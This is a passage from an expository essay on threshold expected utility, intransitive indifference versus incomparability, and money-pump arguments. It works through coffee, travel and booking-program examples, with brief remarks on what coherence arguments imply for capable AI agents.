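Indifference can be intransitive here, but the theorem guarantees only that a preferred option has higher expected utility. An option can have far higher expected utility than another without the agent preferring it, so the theorem puts no limit on how much expected utility the agent might forgo. These preferences also don't describe limited discrimination. Koida proves that if full Independence holds, for indifference as well as strict preference, then his thresholds can only be zero or infinite. The agent then responds to a given kind of change in the probabilities either at every size or never. An agent that never responds to a change, however large, seems unable to compare the options, which is a different problem from failing to notice a small difference.

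### Threshold expected utility

Fishburn left a question open. Which axioms describe an agent that averages utilities by probability, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's does, but has a constant threshold? The rule for such an agent is

p ≻ q exactly when EU(p) > EU(q) + δ, for some constant δ greater than 0.

Dalkıran, Dokumacı and Kara answered the question fifty years later in *Expected Scott-Suppes utility representation* (2018). The rule combines expected utility with the threshold that Scott and Suppes used for finite sets of options. It is usually called by the paper's title, but "threshold expected utility" is a plainer name.

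One solution keeps the assumption that preferences form a semiorder. Koida explains that it moves Independence from the preferences to the trace, which ranks two options by how each compares with every third option. Under the new axiom, if p and q have the same rank in the trace, then mixing each of them half-and-half with any option r gives two mixtures that also have the same rank in the trace.

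A threshold agent can satisfy this. Suppose the coffee agent chooses among lotteries over cups with one to five lumps, where five lumps have a utility of 2.4. It has no preference between a lottery with an expected utility of 0.6 and one with an expected utility of 0.7. But it prefers a lottery with an expected utility of 1.65 to the first and not to the second, so the trace ranks the second higher. The same method separates any two lotteries with different expected utilities, so the trace has no threshold that mixing could push a difference below.

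The example needs the five-lump cup. If three lumps were the maximum, no lottery could be worth more than 1.2. The agent would be indifferent between any lottery worth between 0.2 and 1 and every other lottery, so the trace couldn't separate the lotteries in that range. The trace can recover expected utility only if the best outcome is at least two thresholds above the worst.

The trace also connects the axioms to a utility function. For a semiorder, the trace is complete and transitive, so it can replace the agent's preferences in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a version of the theorem that Israel Herstein and John Milnor published in 1953. It shows that if a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries is continuous, then Independence for equally ranked lotteries and half-and-half mixtures is enough to produce a utility function that averages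 by probability. Dalkıran, Dokumacı and Kara require the same form of Independence of the trace. Applied to the trace, the theorem gives a utility function for an agent whose actual preferences violate Independence.

The remaining step is to show that the threshold is constant and greater than zero. *Geçişsiz Kayıtsızlıklar* ("Intransitive Indifferences"), a Turkish-language survey by Dalkıran (2021), reports that earlier results did not establish this. Philippe Vincke's 1980 theorem gives semiorders a utility function that averages by probability, but the threshold can vary from one lottery to another. Yutaka Nakamura's 1988 theorems cover interval orders and include a version with a constant threshold, but his conditions allow that constant to be zero. The 2018 theorem guarantees a positive constant, and its proof also shows that none of the axioms follows from the others.

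Scott and Suppes showed that every semiorder over finitely many options has a representation with a constant threshold, but they were free to choose the utilities. If utility has to average by probability, the threshold may have to vary. Suppose an agent notices an increase in its chance of winning a prize only if the increase is more than a tenth of the chance it started with, which is how Weber's law says people perceive differences in weight. The agent prefers a 24% chance to a 20% chance, but is indifferent between 54% and 50%. For any finite list of chances above zero, the logarithms of the chances would serve as utilities with a constant threshold. But these utilities don't average by probability, because the logarithm of 50% isn't halfway between the logarithms of 25% and 75%. Requiring utility to average by probability rules out this rescaling, so a constant threshold becomes a substantive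 claim about the agent, and it is false of this one.

Because there are infinitely many lotteries, the theorem also has to exclude the endless chains of strict preference that no constant threshold can represent. *Another Characterization of Expected Scott-Suppes Utility Representation* (Dalkıran and Yıldız, 2021) gives a second axiomatization that approaches the theorem through this requirement. According to a 2021 thesis with the same title, it starts from the conditions that Candeal and Induráin found in 2010 for a constant threshold on uncountable sets, then adds those needed to make a lottery's utility the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

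### Which parts of Independence survive?

The trace is awkward to observe. To find out how an agent ranks two lotteries in this sense, one may have to compare both of them with a great many others. Koida therefore puts his conditions on the preferences themselves, where a few choices can reveal a violation. He assumes that strict preference is transitive, that the agent never prefers a lottery to itself, that preferences are continuous in the probabilities, and that the agent prefers at least one lottery to another. In place of Independence he requires the following:

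- No reversals: if p ≻ q, mixing both with r in the same proportion may leave the agent indifferent, but never makes it prefer the mixture with q.
- Stable indifference: if p ~ q, the agent remains indifferent after both are mixed with r in the same proportion.
- Combined preferences: if p ≻ q and p′ ≻ q′, then a mixture of p and p′ is better than the same mixture of q and q′.
- Equal shifts: if p ~ q, and p′ and q′ differ from each other by exactly the same change in probabilities, then p′ ~ q′.
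- Mixed alternatives: if p and p′ are both indifferent to q, so is every mixture of p and p′.

A threshold agent satisfies all five conditions. For example, if one difference in expected utility is 1.2 and another is 1.6, an equal mixture of the two has a difference of 1.4, which is still above a threshold of 1. The agent that follows Weber's law violates the equal-shifts condition, since it notices an increase from 20% to 24% but not one from 50% to 54%. Koida proves that an agent satisfies all of his conditions exactly when it follows threshold expected utility. His statement of the theorem requires a positive threshold, but an ordinary expected utility maximizer, whose threshold is zero, also meets every condition. Excluding that case requires a further condition that the agent's indifference is intransitive somewhere.

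A picture helps explain why these conditions are enough. With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle, with a certain outcome at each corner. For an expected utility maximizer, equally good lotteries form straight, parallel lines. For the threshold agent, fix a lottery q and divide the triangle into the lotteries the agent finds better than q, worse than q, and indifferent to it. The conditions on mixtures imply that a straight line between two points in one region never leaves that region. Two regions like this can share only a straight border. Under the equal-shifts condition, the two borders are equally far from q, and this distance is the same for every lottery. The lotteries indifferent to q therefore form a straight band of constant width, and Dalkıran's survey presents threshold expected utility this way, as a thicker version of ordinary indifference.

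The list leaves out Independence's claim that a strict preference always survives when both lotteries are mixed with the same third lottery. The converse still holds for a threshold agent. If the agent prefers a 10% chance of p to a 10% chance of q, with the same lottery otherwise, then it also prefers p to q, because removing the shared part makes the difference ten times as large. Fishburn defends this direction of the axiom by observing that a shared part "tends to weaken the difference between the two mixtures". But that observation is an equally good reason to expect that some preferences won't survive when a shared part is added, which Fishburn's axiom doesn't allow.

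The condition against reversals keeps thresholds from explaining the best-known violations of Independence. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the “almost implies near” phenomenon*, discuss a version of the Allais paradox that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested in the 1970s. In that test, 82% of people chose a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds over an 80% chance of 4,000, but 83% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with every chance of winning divided by four. A threshold agent that prefers the certain 3,000 might well be indifferent between the second pair, because the difference in expected utility is a quarter as large, but it can't prefer the 20% chance of 4,000. And if people had been indifferent and picked at random, about half of them would have chosen it, not 83%. These people depart from expected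 utility in some other way, whether or not they also have thresholds.

### Measuring probabilities with thresholds

The lotteries so far had known probabilities. Savage's theorem instead starts from choices between acts, each of which gives an outcome in every possible state of the world, and assumes that preferences form a weak order. Gilboa and Lapson, whom Koida cites among those who extended Luce's theory, found in 1995 that an expected utility theorem like Savage's needs considerably weaker axioms for semiorders than for weak orders. This is surprising because semiorders are more general than weak orders, so one would expect the theorem to need stronger axioms.

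A threshold carries information about the size of differences. Suppose an act yields x if it rains and y if it stays dry, and the agent's preferences between rainy-day outcomes never depend on what it gets on dry days. For a weak order, this condition fixes only how the agent ranks the rainy-day outcomes. An agent that values an act at x + y + xy² satisfies it for all positive amounts, because more x is always better. But no rescaling can turn this value into the sum of a rainy-day part and a dry-day part. Expected utility is such a sum, so for weak orders the theorem needs a further axiom to exclude these agents.

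If the same agent has a threshold of 1, it is indifferent to increasing x by 0.6 when y is 0, because the increase adds only 0.6 to the value of the act. When y is 1, the same increase adds 1.2, so the agent strictly prefers it. The agent therefore violates the condition it satisfied without a threshold. For any agent that satisfies the condition, whether a rainy-day improvement is just noticeable cannot depend on what happens on dry days. Each just-noticeable improvement then adds one threshold to the value of the act, so the act's overall value is the sum of the values of the two states.

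Counting thresholds also gives the agent's probabilities. Suppose that replacing the worst prize with the best only if it rains moves the agent up six thresholds, while making the same replacement only if it stays dry moves the agent up three. If the prizes are worth the same to the agent in any weather, then the agent treats rain as twice as likely as dry weather, so its probability of rain is two thirds.

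Savage's counterpart to Independence, the sure-thing principle, also suits threshold agents better than Independence does. It says that the choice between two acts shouldn't depend on the outcome in states where both acts have the same outcome. Changing this shared outcome doesn't change the difference in expected utility between the acts. Applying Independence changes the probability of the shared part, and with it the size of the difference. So an agent with a constant threshold satisfies the sure-thing principle but violates Independence.

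### Within one threshold of the best

Suppose an agent that follows threshold expected utility picks an option from a finite list and prefers no other option on the list to it. The expected utility of its choice is at most δ below the highest on the list, because otherwise the agent would prefer the best option. The same bound holds if the agent goes through the list one option at a time and switches only when it strictly prefers the new option to the one it is holding.

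The theorem does not determine which option within the threshold the agent will choose. Two agents with the same utilities and the same threshold can choose differently from the same list, perhaps because one takes the first acceptable option and the other the last. The bound is more informative when more is at stake. For the coffee agent, whose five cups range in utility from 0 to 2.4, a choice within 1 of the best could be either four or five lumps. For the robot that would lose 1,000 units if destroyed, being within 1 of the best rules out almost every serious mistake.

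Game theory already had a similar idea, the epsilon-equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In an epsilon-equilibrium, which the economist Roy Radner used in 1980, no player could gain more than some small amount ε by doing so. Dalkıran points out in a survey that if the players follow threshold expected utility and nobody strictly prefers to change strategy, the result is an epsilon-equilibrium, with each player's threshold in place of ε. Economists can then treat ε as a fact about the players' preferences. Dalkıran connects this to Herbert Simon's view that people behave well enough without behaving optimally.

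Even a small threshold can have large effects in a game. Suppose two players meet for ten rounds. In each round they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player plans to cooperate until the other defects, and to defect from then on. A player who abandons this plan can gain at most 2 points, by defecting in the last round. Two exact maximizers would both defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. They defect throughout and get 10 points each. If both players have a threshold of at least 2 points for the whole game, they can cooperate throughout and get 30 points each.

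Chambers and Echenique obtain a bound of this kind for agents who can detect every difference and whose indifference is transitive, but who satisfy Independence only approximately. In one version of the result, a lottery has score p if the agent finds it exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best prize with probability p and the worst prize otherwise. For an expected utility maximizer, the score of a mixture is the probability-weighted average of the scores of its parts. Chambers and Echenique allow the score to differ from this average by up to ε. They prove that the agent's utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, then differ from those of some expected utility maximizer by less than ε for lotteries with two outcomes, and by less than 2ε for lotteries with three.

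The Allais pattern requires only a small tolerance of this kind. Using published estimates of how people weigh probabilities, Chambers and Echenique calculate that if the 25% chance of $3,000 becomes 27%, the typical agent prefers it to the 20% chance of $4,000, and the pattern disappears. Over all the lotteries they consider, the estimated utilities differ from expected utilities by at most about 0.1. If an agent maximizes a utility that is always within 0.1 of expected utility, its choice is within 0.2 of the best in expected utility, since it can overrate what it chooses by up to 0.1 and underrate the best option by up to 0.1.

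### What a coherence argument would still have to justify

These theorems, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, do not show that an agent with other preferences would lose anything. Anyone arguing that capable agents will follow threshold expected utility would have to defend the axioms separately. The ordinary money pump supports one of them, since it works against agents with circular strict preferences, but the rest need other arguments.

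A constant threshold makes sense if the agent ignores small differences to save effort and close comparisons all take about the same effort to settle. The delivery robot with its five-second threshold is an example. But the effort often varies. A navigation system may need much more time to assess a road it has never used than one it uses every day. It would then do better with a wider threshold for the unfamiliar road, and its preferences might no longer form a semiorder. Optimization pressure would push such a system toward thresholds that depend on how much computation a comparison takes, and these would be constant only in special cases.

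Exact averaging by probability is harder to defend. Suppose an agent has a threshold of 1 and values each lottery at its expected utility plus or minus an error of up to 0.2, which is fixed for each lottery. If it prefers p to q, it values p more than 1 above q, so p's expected utility is more than 0.6 higher. Its strict preferences therefore all agree with expected utility, and every exchange it would pay for is an improvement. Even so, the agent can violate both Koida's conditions and Independence for the trace, because the difference in expected utility needed for a preference varies slightly with the errors. It isn't obvious what the agent loses by violating them.

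Perhaps a coherence argument doesn't need the exact axioms. The agent with errors of up to 0.2 still makes choices within 1.4 of the best, and a looser bound of this kind may be enough to predict how a capable system will behave. But any such bound depends on the agent always having a strict preference when the difference in expected utility is large enough. An agent that discriminates poorly can meet this condition, but one that can't compare some of its options at all may still have no strict preference between them, however much better one becomes.

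## Is threshold indifference the same as incomparability?

An agent may prefer neither of two options because the difference between them is too small to register, or because it has no ranking of them. Either kind of agent can prefer C to A while having no preference between A and B or between B and C, so this pattern alone doesn't show which kind an agent is. The two kinds violate different axioms, so a defender of coherence needs different arguments against them.

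### Austin, Boston and a dollar

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson discusses someone who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston. They remain indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar, even though they prefer the free Boston trip to the one that costs a dollar. The one-dollar trip is a souring of the free one, meaning that it is worse in one respect the person cares about and otherwise the same. As with Thornley's Fabergé egg and wedding album, the two free trips can't be exactly tied, because then the person would prefer the free Austin trip to the one-dollar Boston trip.

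Gustafsson says that an agent is indifferent between A and B if A ≽ B and B ≽ A, and that it has a preferential gap if neither holds. By itself, this is only a difference in labels, since relabelling every indifference of an expected utility maximizer as a gap would not make the agent any easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap must survive at least some sourings, which are changes that make one option worse. This gives us the small-improvement test. If one option is made slightly better and the agent still has no preference, the two options were not exactly tied.

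A threshold agent can give the same result. The coffee agent prefers three lumps to one but has no preference between two lumps and either of the others, just as the traveller has none between Austin and either Boston trip. The small-improvement test can rule out an exact tie, but it can't distinguish a threshold from a missing ranking. The traveller's three choices therefore don't prove incomparability, though it seems the natural explanation because a dollar is so little compared with a trip.

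### Several utility functions that must agree

The standard model of incomparability gives the agent a set U of utility functions instead of one. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, state the main theorem, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004. An agent whose preferences are transitive and continuous and satisfy Independence, but may be incomplete, follows the rule

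p ≽ q exactly when EU(p; u) ≥ EU(q; u) for every u in U,

where EU(p; u) is the expected utility of p according to u. If the functions disagree about two lotteries, the agent has no ranking of them. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets the set as an agent's uncertainty about its own future tastes.

Suppose the traveller has two utility functions, measured in dollars. One gives weight to live music and values Austin at 300 and Boston at 200. The other gives weight to the sea and values Austin at 200 and Boston at 300. Charging a dollar for Boston lowers its values to 199 and 299. The free Boston trip has a higher value than the one-dollar trip on both functions, so the traveller prefers it. Austin has a higher value than either Boston trip on the first function but a lower value on the second, so the traveller prefers neither city. Adding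 a $150 voucher to the Austin trip would raise its values to 450 and 350. The traveller would then prefer Austin, because its value would be higher than Boston's on both functions.

This agent satisfies Independence but not Completeness. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery multiplies the difference in expected utility between them by the same positive number under each of the agent's utility functions, so no difference changes sign or disappears. The traveller still prefers a one-in-a-million chance of the free Boston trip to the same chance of the more expensive one, though a threshold agent would not notice the difference. If we count every missing preference as indifference, threshold expected utility satisfies Completeness but violates Independence, and its indifference is intransitive.

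Of these two axioms, Completeness has long seemed the easier to give up. Robert Aumann, who began the study of expected utility without it in 1962, called it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, 2021). But giving up Completeness doesn't guarantee that Independence will hold. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) describes a model by Manzini and Mariotti that uses intervals of utility instead of a set of functions. In that model, a strict preference between two lotteries typically disappears when they have a large enough part in common. An agent that can't rank two options because its estimates on a single scale are imprecise may therefore behave much like an agent with a threshold.

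In Evren's version of the theorem, which assumes a different kind of continuity, each of the agent's utility functions respects all of its strict preferences. If every mixture of the available options is also available, the options the agent might choose are exactly those that maximize at least one of these functions. An observer who sees one such choice can't tell this agent from an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

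An agent has more freedom when mixtures aren't available. Suppose both of the traveller's functions assign Chicago a value of 240. The traveller might go to Chicago, since they prefer neither Austin nor Boston to it. But no weighted average of the two functions makes Chicago the best of the three, because any such average assigns either Austin or Boston at least 250. If the traveller could also flip a coin between Austin and Boston, both functions would assign the coin flip 250, so the traveller would prefer it to Chicago. A threshold agent can't have these preferences, because if it is indifferent between Chicago and each of the other cities, it is also indifferent between Chicago and a coin flip between them.

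### Incomplete or intransitive?

The same utility functions can also describe an agent with complete preferences. Suppose the agent likes p at least as much as q when *some* function, rather than every function, assigns p at least as high a utility. The traveller now likes Austin at least as much as Boston and Boston at least as much as Austin, and so is indifferent between them. Hara and colleagues prove that this rule describes agents whose preferences are complete and continuous, satisfy Independence, and have transitive strict preference, but whose indifference can be intransitive.

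In their example, prizes range from 0 to 1, and the agent has two utility functions: the size of the prize and its square. A coin flip between 0 and 1 has an expected utility of 0.5 under both. A guaranteed prize of 0.5 has utilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and a guaranteed 0.6 has utilities of 0.6 and 0.36. The agent is indifferent between the coin flip and each guaranteed prize, but prefers 0.6 to 0.5. This looks exactly like the coffee pattern, even though the agent satisfies Independence and can detect any difference between guaranteed prizes. Fishburn's results imply that no semiorder or interval order can describe this agent's preferences over all lotteries.

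The paper's general model groups the utility functions into sets called coalitions, which may overlap. p ≽ q when every coalition contains some function that rates p at least as high as q. This is the model of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok if each coalition has one member, and the rule in the last example if there is only one coalition. Hara and colleagues show that if preferences satisfy Independence and the agent likes each lottery at least as much as itself, they fit the general model, even if they are incomplete, intransitive or circular.

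If the preferences are also complete and continuous, and strict preferences never form a cycle, all the coalitions can share a utility function. An agent that maximized the expected value of this function would never choose a lottery when it strictly preferred another available one. This partly supports coherence arguments, but the agent is free to choose in other ways. The result also assumes Independence, so it doesn't cover threshold agents.

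Whether we call a missing preference indifference or incomparability can also decide whether the agent violates an axiom, even when its strict preferences are the same in both cases. *Expected utility without full transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2014) replaces transitivity with a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency, which forbids any circle of weak preferences (≽) that contains at least one strict preference. Suppose the coffee agent is indifferent between neighbouring cups. Then it likes one lump at least as much as two, and two at least as much as three, but strictly prefers three to one, which is a forbidden circle. If the agent instead finds neighbouring cups incomparable, its only preference among different cups is for three lumps over one, so there is no circle and it satisfies the condition.

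Suzumura proved in 1976 that preferences are Suzumura consistent exactly when they can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking without overturning any of them. If neighbouring cups are incomparable, we can do this by ranking three lumps above two and two above one. But if the agent is indifferent between neighbouring cups, any complete and transitive ranking that keeps its preference for three lumps over one must overturn an indifference. So anyone who argues that rational agents must be Suzumura consistent has to show that this agent is indifferent between neighbouring cups before the argument counts against the agent.

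Bossert and Suzumura cite Luce's coffee example as a reason not to assume transitive indifference, but their representation theorem doesn't describe a threshold agent. In their theory, an agent can be indifferent between two lotteries only if their expected utilities are exactly equal, so the theory can accommodate the coffee preferences only by leaving some cups unranked. The theorem also requires the agent to rank mixtures of the best and worst outcomes by the exact chance of the best one. A threshold agent fails this requirement because it doesn't notice the difference between a 50% chance and a 50.1% chance.

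### Thresholds that depend on direction

We need a model that includes both kinds of agent and makes them behave differently. Koida's full model, of which threshold expected utility is a special case, does this by letting the threshold depend on both lotteries:

p ≻ q exactly when EU(p) > EU(q) + δ(p, q).

The threshold δ(p, q) depends only on the direction of the change from q to p, meaning which outcomes gain probability, which lose it, and in what proportions. Moving 10% of the probability from Boston to Austin has the same direction as moving 50%, so both changes have the same threshold. Adding a dollar to a prize has a different direction, so its threshold may differ.

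In one of Koida's examples, the starting amount is $200 and the options are $201 for certain, $200 for certain, and a coin flip between $150 and $300. Most people would take $201 over $200, however little a dollar means to them, because it is obviously better. But someone might have no preference between the coin flip and either certain amount. In the model, the threshold can be zero when one lottery is at least as likely as the other to reach any given amount, and infinite when neither lottery has this advantage.

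The central axiom, irresolute independence, combines no reversals and stable indifference, two conditions from his theorem on threshold expected utility. The coffee agent and the traveller both satisfy it. Mixing both options with a third lottery can turn the coffee agent's preference for three lumps over one into indifference, but the traveller still prefers the cheaper Boston trip after any such mixing.

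A finite threshold represents imperfect discrimination, because a large enough change in the same direction would produce a preference. If the agent's utility functions still rank the lotteries differently however much probability moves, the threshold is infinite and represents uncertainty about tastes. The trace ranks two options by comparing each of them with every third option. Koida proves that, apart from borderline cases, the trace ranks two lotteries when the threshold between them is finite and leaves them unranked when it is infinite. Full Independence permits only thresholds of zero or infinity, so it allows uncertain tastes but not imperfect discrimination.

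An observer can tell a finite threshold from an infinite one only if the options differ enough in expected utility. If the only options were coffee with one lump, coffee with two lumps and lotteries over them, no difference in expected utility would exceed 0.6, so the coffee agent would never show a preference and its threshold of 1 would look infinite. Adding a cup with three lumps would reveal that the threshold is finite.

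### Telling them apart by their choices

Even with good data, it can be hard to tell why an agent has no preference. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) notes that it isn't obvious how to distinguish indifference from incomparability when an agent's preferences may be incomplete. An agent that chooses differently on different occasions might be indifferent, unable to decide, or trying out an option it doesn't consider best. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, develop methods for identifying each cause. But if strict preferences are reliable, four options are sometimes enough to rule out a threshold.

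Suppose the traveller also prefers a free trip to Austin to the same trip for a dollar, but has no preference between the one-dollar Austin trip and the free Boston trip. The traveller now has a strict preference within each city and none between the cities, which is the two-pairs pattern that interval orders forbid. Gustafsson's original example contains only one pair. He assumes that if an agent still has no preference between two options after one is made worse, the same would be true after some worsening of the other instead, because the agent's perplexity about the comparison should apply in both directions. The assumption is plausible, and an observer can check it by offering the fourth trip.

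A threshold alone can't produce this pattern, whichever cups of coffee we choose. If each cup is soured by a charge large enough to notice, the agent must strictly prefer at least one of the free cups to the soured version of the other. For example, suppose cups with three and four lumps have utilities of 1.2 and 1.8, and a charge lowers each by 1.1, to 0.1 and 0.7. The agent notices this charge when it compares a soured cup with the same cup for free. It has no preference between the free three-lump cup and the soured four-lump cup, whose utilities differ by 0.5, but it prefers the free four-lump cup to the soured three-lump cup, because that difference is 1.7.

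The trips also produce a conflict in the trace. The agent prefers each free trip to the more expensive trip to the same city, but not to the more expensive trip to the other city. So the trace ranks neither city above the other, and in Koida's model the threshold between them must be infinite.

This conclusion depends on his other axioms. Imagine a booking program that prefers one trip to another if it is better in some respect and worse in none. Otherwise it estimates what each trip is worth and prefers one only if the estimates differ by more than $50. If it values Austin and Boston at $250 each, it shows the two-pairs pattern, since it always prefers the cheaper of two otherwise identical trips, even if they differ by only a dollar. It can still rank the cities, because it would choose Austin if its estimate for Austin rose to $310. The program violates Koida's combined-preferences condition,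 because an even mixture of a $60 advantage for Austin and a $1 saving on Boston is worth only $30.50, which is below its threshold. The two-pairs pattern therefore shows that no utility scale with a threshold of Luce's or Fishburn's kind describes the agent, but the agent may still have an estimate of which option is better.

Reducing the probabilities can remove the program's preference but not the traveller's. The program prefers Austin with a $60 voucher to Boston, but it has no preference between a 10% chance of each, because the difference is then worth only $6. The traveller with two utility functions prefers Austin with a $150 voucher to Boston, and still prefers a 10% chance of the first to a 10% chance of the second, because the differences in utility shrink from 250 and 50 to 25 and 5 but remain positive.

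Limited computing power explains the program's missing preferences better than it explains the traveller's. Gustafsson points out that Completeness only requires an agent to have a procedure for ranking any two options when it compares them. The agent doesn't need to store a ranking of every pair, just as a calculator doesn't need to store every sum. The booking program has such a procedure, though a coarse one. A faster computer might let the program reduce its $50 threshold, but it wouldn't determine how much live music is worth a day by the sea to the traveller.

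## Can an agent with a threshold be forced to pay for what it already has?

A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require every step of it. The taxi pump can't force an agent with a threshold, because the agent has no circle of strict preferences, but a better-designed series of offers might. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses several such series to argue that rational preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. He explicitly applies this argument to a person who can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups of coffee.

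### Pumping an agent that looks ahead

The taxi pump fails even against circular preferences if the traveller knows which offers are coming and plans ahead. The usual method is backward induction, in which the agent predicts its last choice, uses that to predict the one before, and works back to the start. In San Jose, the traveller would pay to return to Berkeley. Taking the taxi from San Francisco to San Jose would therefore lead back to Berkeley, and the traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley. So they take the first taxi, from Berkeley to San Francisco, refuse the second, and end up in a city they prefer to the one they started in.

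Wlodek Rabinowicz responded with a money pump in which the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses, making at most three offers. An agent with circular preferences that uses backward induction then makes all three trades. But its reasoning depends on predictions about what it would do after refusing an offer it should have accepted. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty objects that an agent that has already chosen irrationally once may have reason to doubt that its next choice will be rational.

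Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose the traveller is in Berkeley and knows that an exploiter will make these offers, each one only if they refuse the one before:

1. Pay $50 to stay in Berkeley and receive no more offers.
2. Take a free ride to San Jose.
3. Take a free ride to San Francisco.

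The traveller would accept the third offer, because they prefer San Francisco to Berkeley. If they refuse the ride to San Jose, they will therefore end up in San Francisco. They would take the ride, because they prefer San Jose to San Francisco. So if they refuse to pay the $50, they will end up in San Jose, and they would rather be in Berkeley with $50 less. They pay to stay in Berkeley, although they could have stayed for free by refusing all three offers.

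Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so the traveller only needs to trust that they will choose rationally if their earlier choices were rational. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first two offers. The traveller could then count on accepting the third, which would make it irrational to refuse the second. So if it is rational to refuse the first offer, the traveller will accept the second. But then refusing the first means going to San Jose, which is worse than paying, so refusing it is irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a longer series in which an agent pays more than a million dollars because its circular preferences persist however much it has paid.

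Dougherty's argument avoids backward induction. Jones has circular preferences among vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and she starts with a pint of each. Someone offers to swap each flavor for the one she prefers to it, and charges for one of the swaps. She prefers to accept each offer whatever she does about the other two, so looking ahead doesn't help her. She ends up with the same three pints and less money. The argument assumes that her preferences between flavors don't depend on how much ice cream she has, and that no choice influences the others.

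All these pumps work only if the agent has a strict preference at every step. Suppose the coffee agent faces the Upfront Money Pump with a three-lump cup. Its utilities for one, two and three lumps are 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and its threshold is 1. The exploiter first offers to let it keep the cup for a charge, then to swap the cup for one lump, and then to swap it for two. At the last offer, the agent is indifferent, so it might keep three lumps or take two. It has no reason to accept one lump earlier, because one is worse than three and no better than two. If it refuses to pay, it therefore gets two or three lumps for free, and it doesn't prefer three lumps with a charge to either outcome. Gustafsson agrees that the pump doesn't work here, so he looks for ways to turn intransitive indifference into a preference cycle.

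### Can a small charge break a tie?

One way is to add sourings. Suppose a person prefers three lumps to one but is indifferent between one and two, and between two and three. *Money-Pump Arguments* turns these preferences into a circle as follows:

1. Put a charge on the three-lump cup that is small enough for the person still to prefer it to one lump.
2. The person was indifferent between two lumps and three, so the charge should tip the balance. They now prefer two lumps for free to three with the charge.
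3. Put a charge on the two-lump cup that is small enough for the person still to prefer it to three lumps with the charge.
4. The person was indifferent between one lump and two, so this charge should tip the balance as well. They now prefer one lump for free to two with the charge.

The person now strictly prefers one lump to two lumps with a charge, two lumps with a charge to three lumps with a charge, and three lumps with a charge to one lump. These preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump works.

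The second and fourth steps assume that a souring always breaks an indifference. This assumption fails for a threshold agent. If a charge lowers the utility of the three-lump cup from 1.2 to 1.1, the agent still prefers that cup to one lump. But it is indifferent between two lumps for free and three with the charge, since their utilities differ by only 0.5. Gustafsson acknowledges that the assumption is a special case of Transitivity, and that relying on it partly assumes what he is trying to prove.

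The first step also has a problem. Gustafsson requires the agent to prefer the free three-lump cup to the same cup with a charge, since otherwise paying the charge wouldn't count as a loss to the agent. The coffee agent notices a charge only if it lowers utility by more than 1, which would leave the three-lump cup with less than 0.2. The agent would then no longer prefer that cup to one lump. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers one option to another must do so by some margin. The coffee agent does, but its margin is only 0.2, and it can't notice a charge that small.

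In a footnote, Gustafsson suggests replacing the charge with a chance of a charge when an agent cares only about things that come in discrete steps, such as the smallest noticeable differences in pleasure. A 10% chance of a charge worth 1.1 lowers the value of the three-lump cup by 0.11, so the agent still prefers it to one lump. But this makes it even harder for the charge to break the agent's indifference between two lumps and three. No choice of charges or probabilities can produce a circle if the agent follows threshold expected utility, because its strict preferences are transitive.

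Gustafsson has another pump that needs weaker assumptions, for an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. The agent starts with A, and the exploiter offers to swap it for A with a charge, then B, then a slightly improved C, and finally ordinary C. The agent might accept ordinary C at the end, so it would do better to take the improved C before that. But it prefers B to the improved C, and A with a charge to B, so it pays at the start. This is an argument that *strict* preference should be transitive, which it already is for a threshold agent. Gustafsson notes that the argument doesn't carry over to the coffee drinker. The drinker is indifferent between two lumps and each of the other cups, so an improved two-lump cup might be better than either.

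### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson says that if a souring need not break an indifference, then that indifference is insensitive to sourings in the same way as a preferential gap, so the agent is open to a version of the money pump he uses against incomplete preferences. If he is right, a threshold agent can avoid one pump only by exposing itself to another.

Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that philosophers usually assume Transitivity and infer from such insensitivity that the agent's preferences are incomplete. One can just as well assume Completeness and infer that Transitivity fails. Gustafsson's reply applies either way, because it requires only that the agent's strict preferences have the right pattern.

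His example of a preferential gap is a person who can't compare an apple and an orange. Suppose that a cent or two makes no difference to this, though the person always prefers to pay less for the same fruit. They have an apple, and they know that the exploiter will make the following offers, each one only if they refuse the one before:

1. Keep the apple for one cent, with no more offers.
2. Keep the apple for two cents, with no more offers.
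3. Swap the apple for the orange, with no more offers.
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay one cent.

If the person refuses all four, they keep the apple for free. They again reason backward:

- At the fourth offer, they have no preference between the apple and the orange with a charge, so they might choose either.
- At the third, they can have the orange for free. If they refuse, they might get the apple, which they don't prefer to the orange, or the orange with a charge, which is worse. They have something to lose by refusing and nothing to gain, so they take the orange.
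- At the second, they have no preference between the apple for two cents and the orange, so they might choose either.
- At the first, they can have the apple for one cent. If they refuse, they might get the orange, which they don't prefer, or the apple for two cents, which is worse. So they pay the cent.

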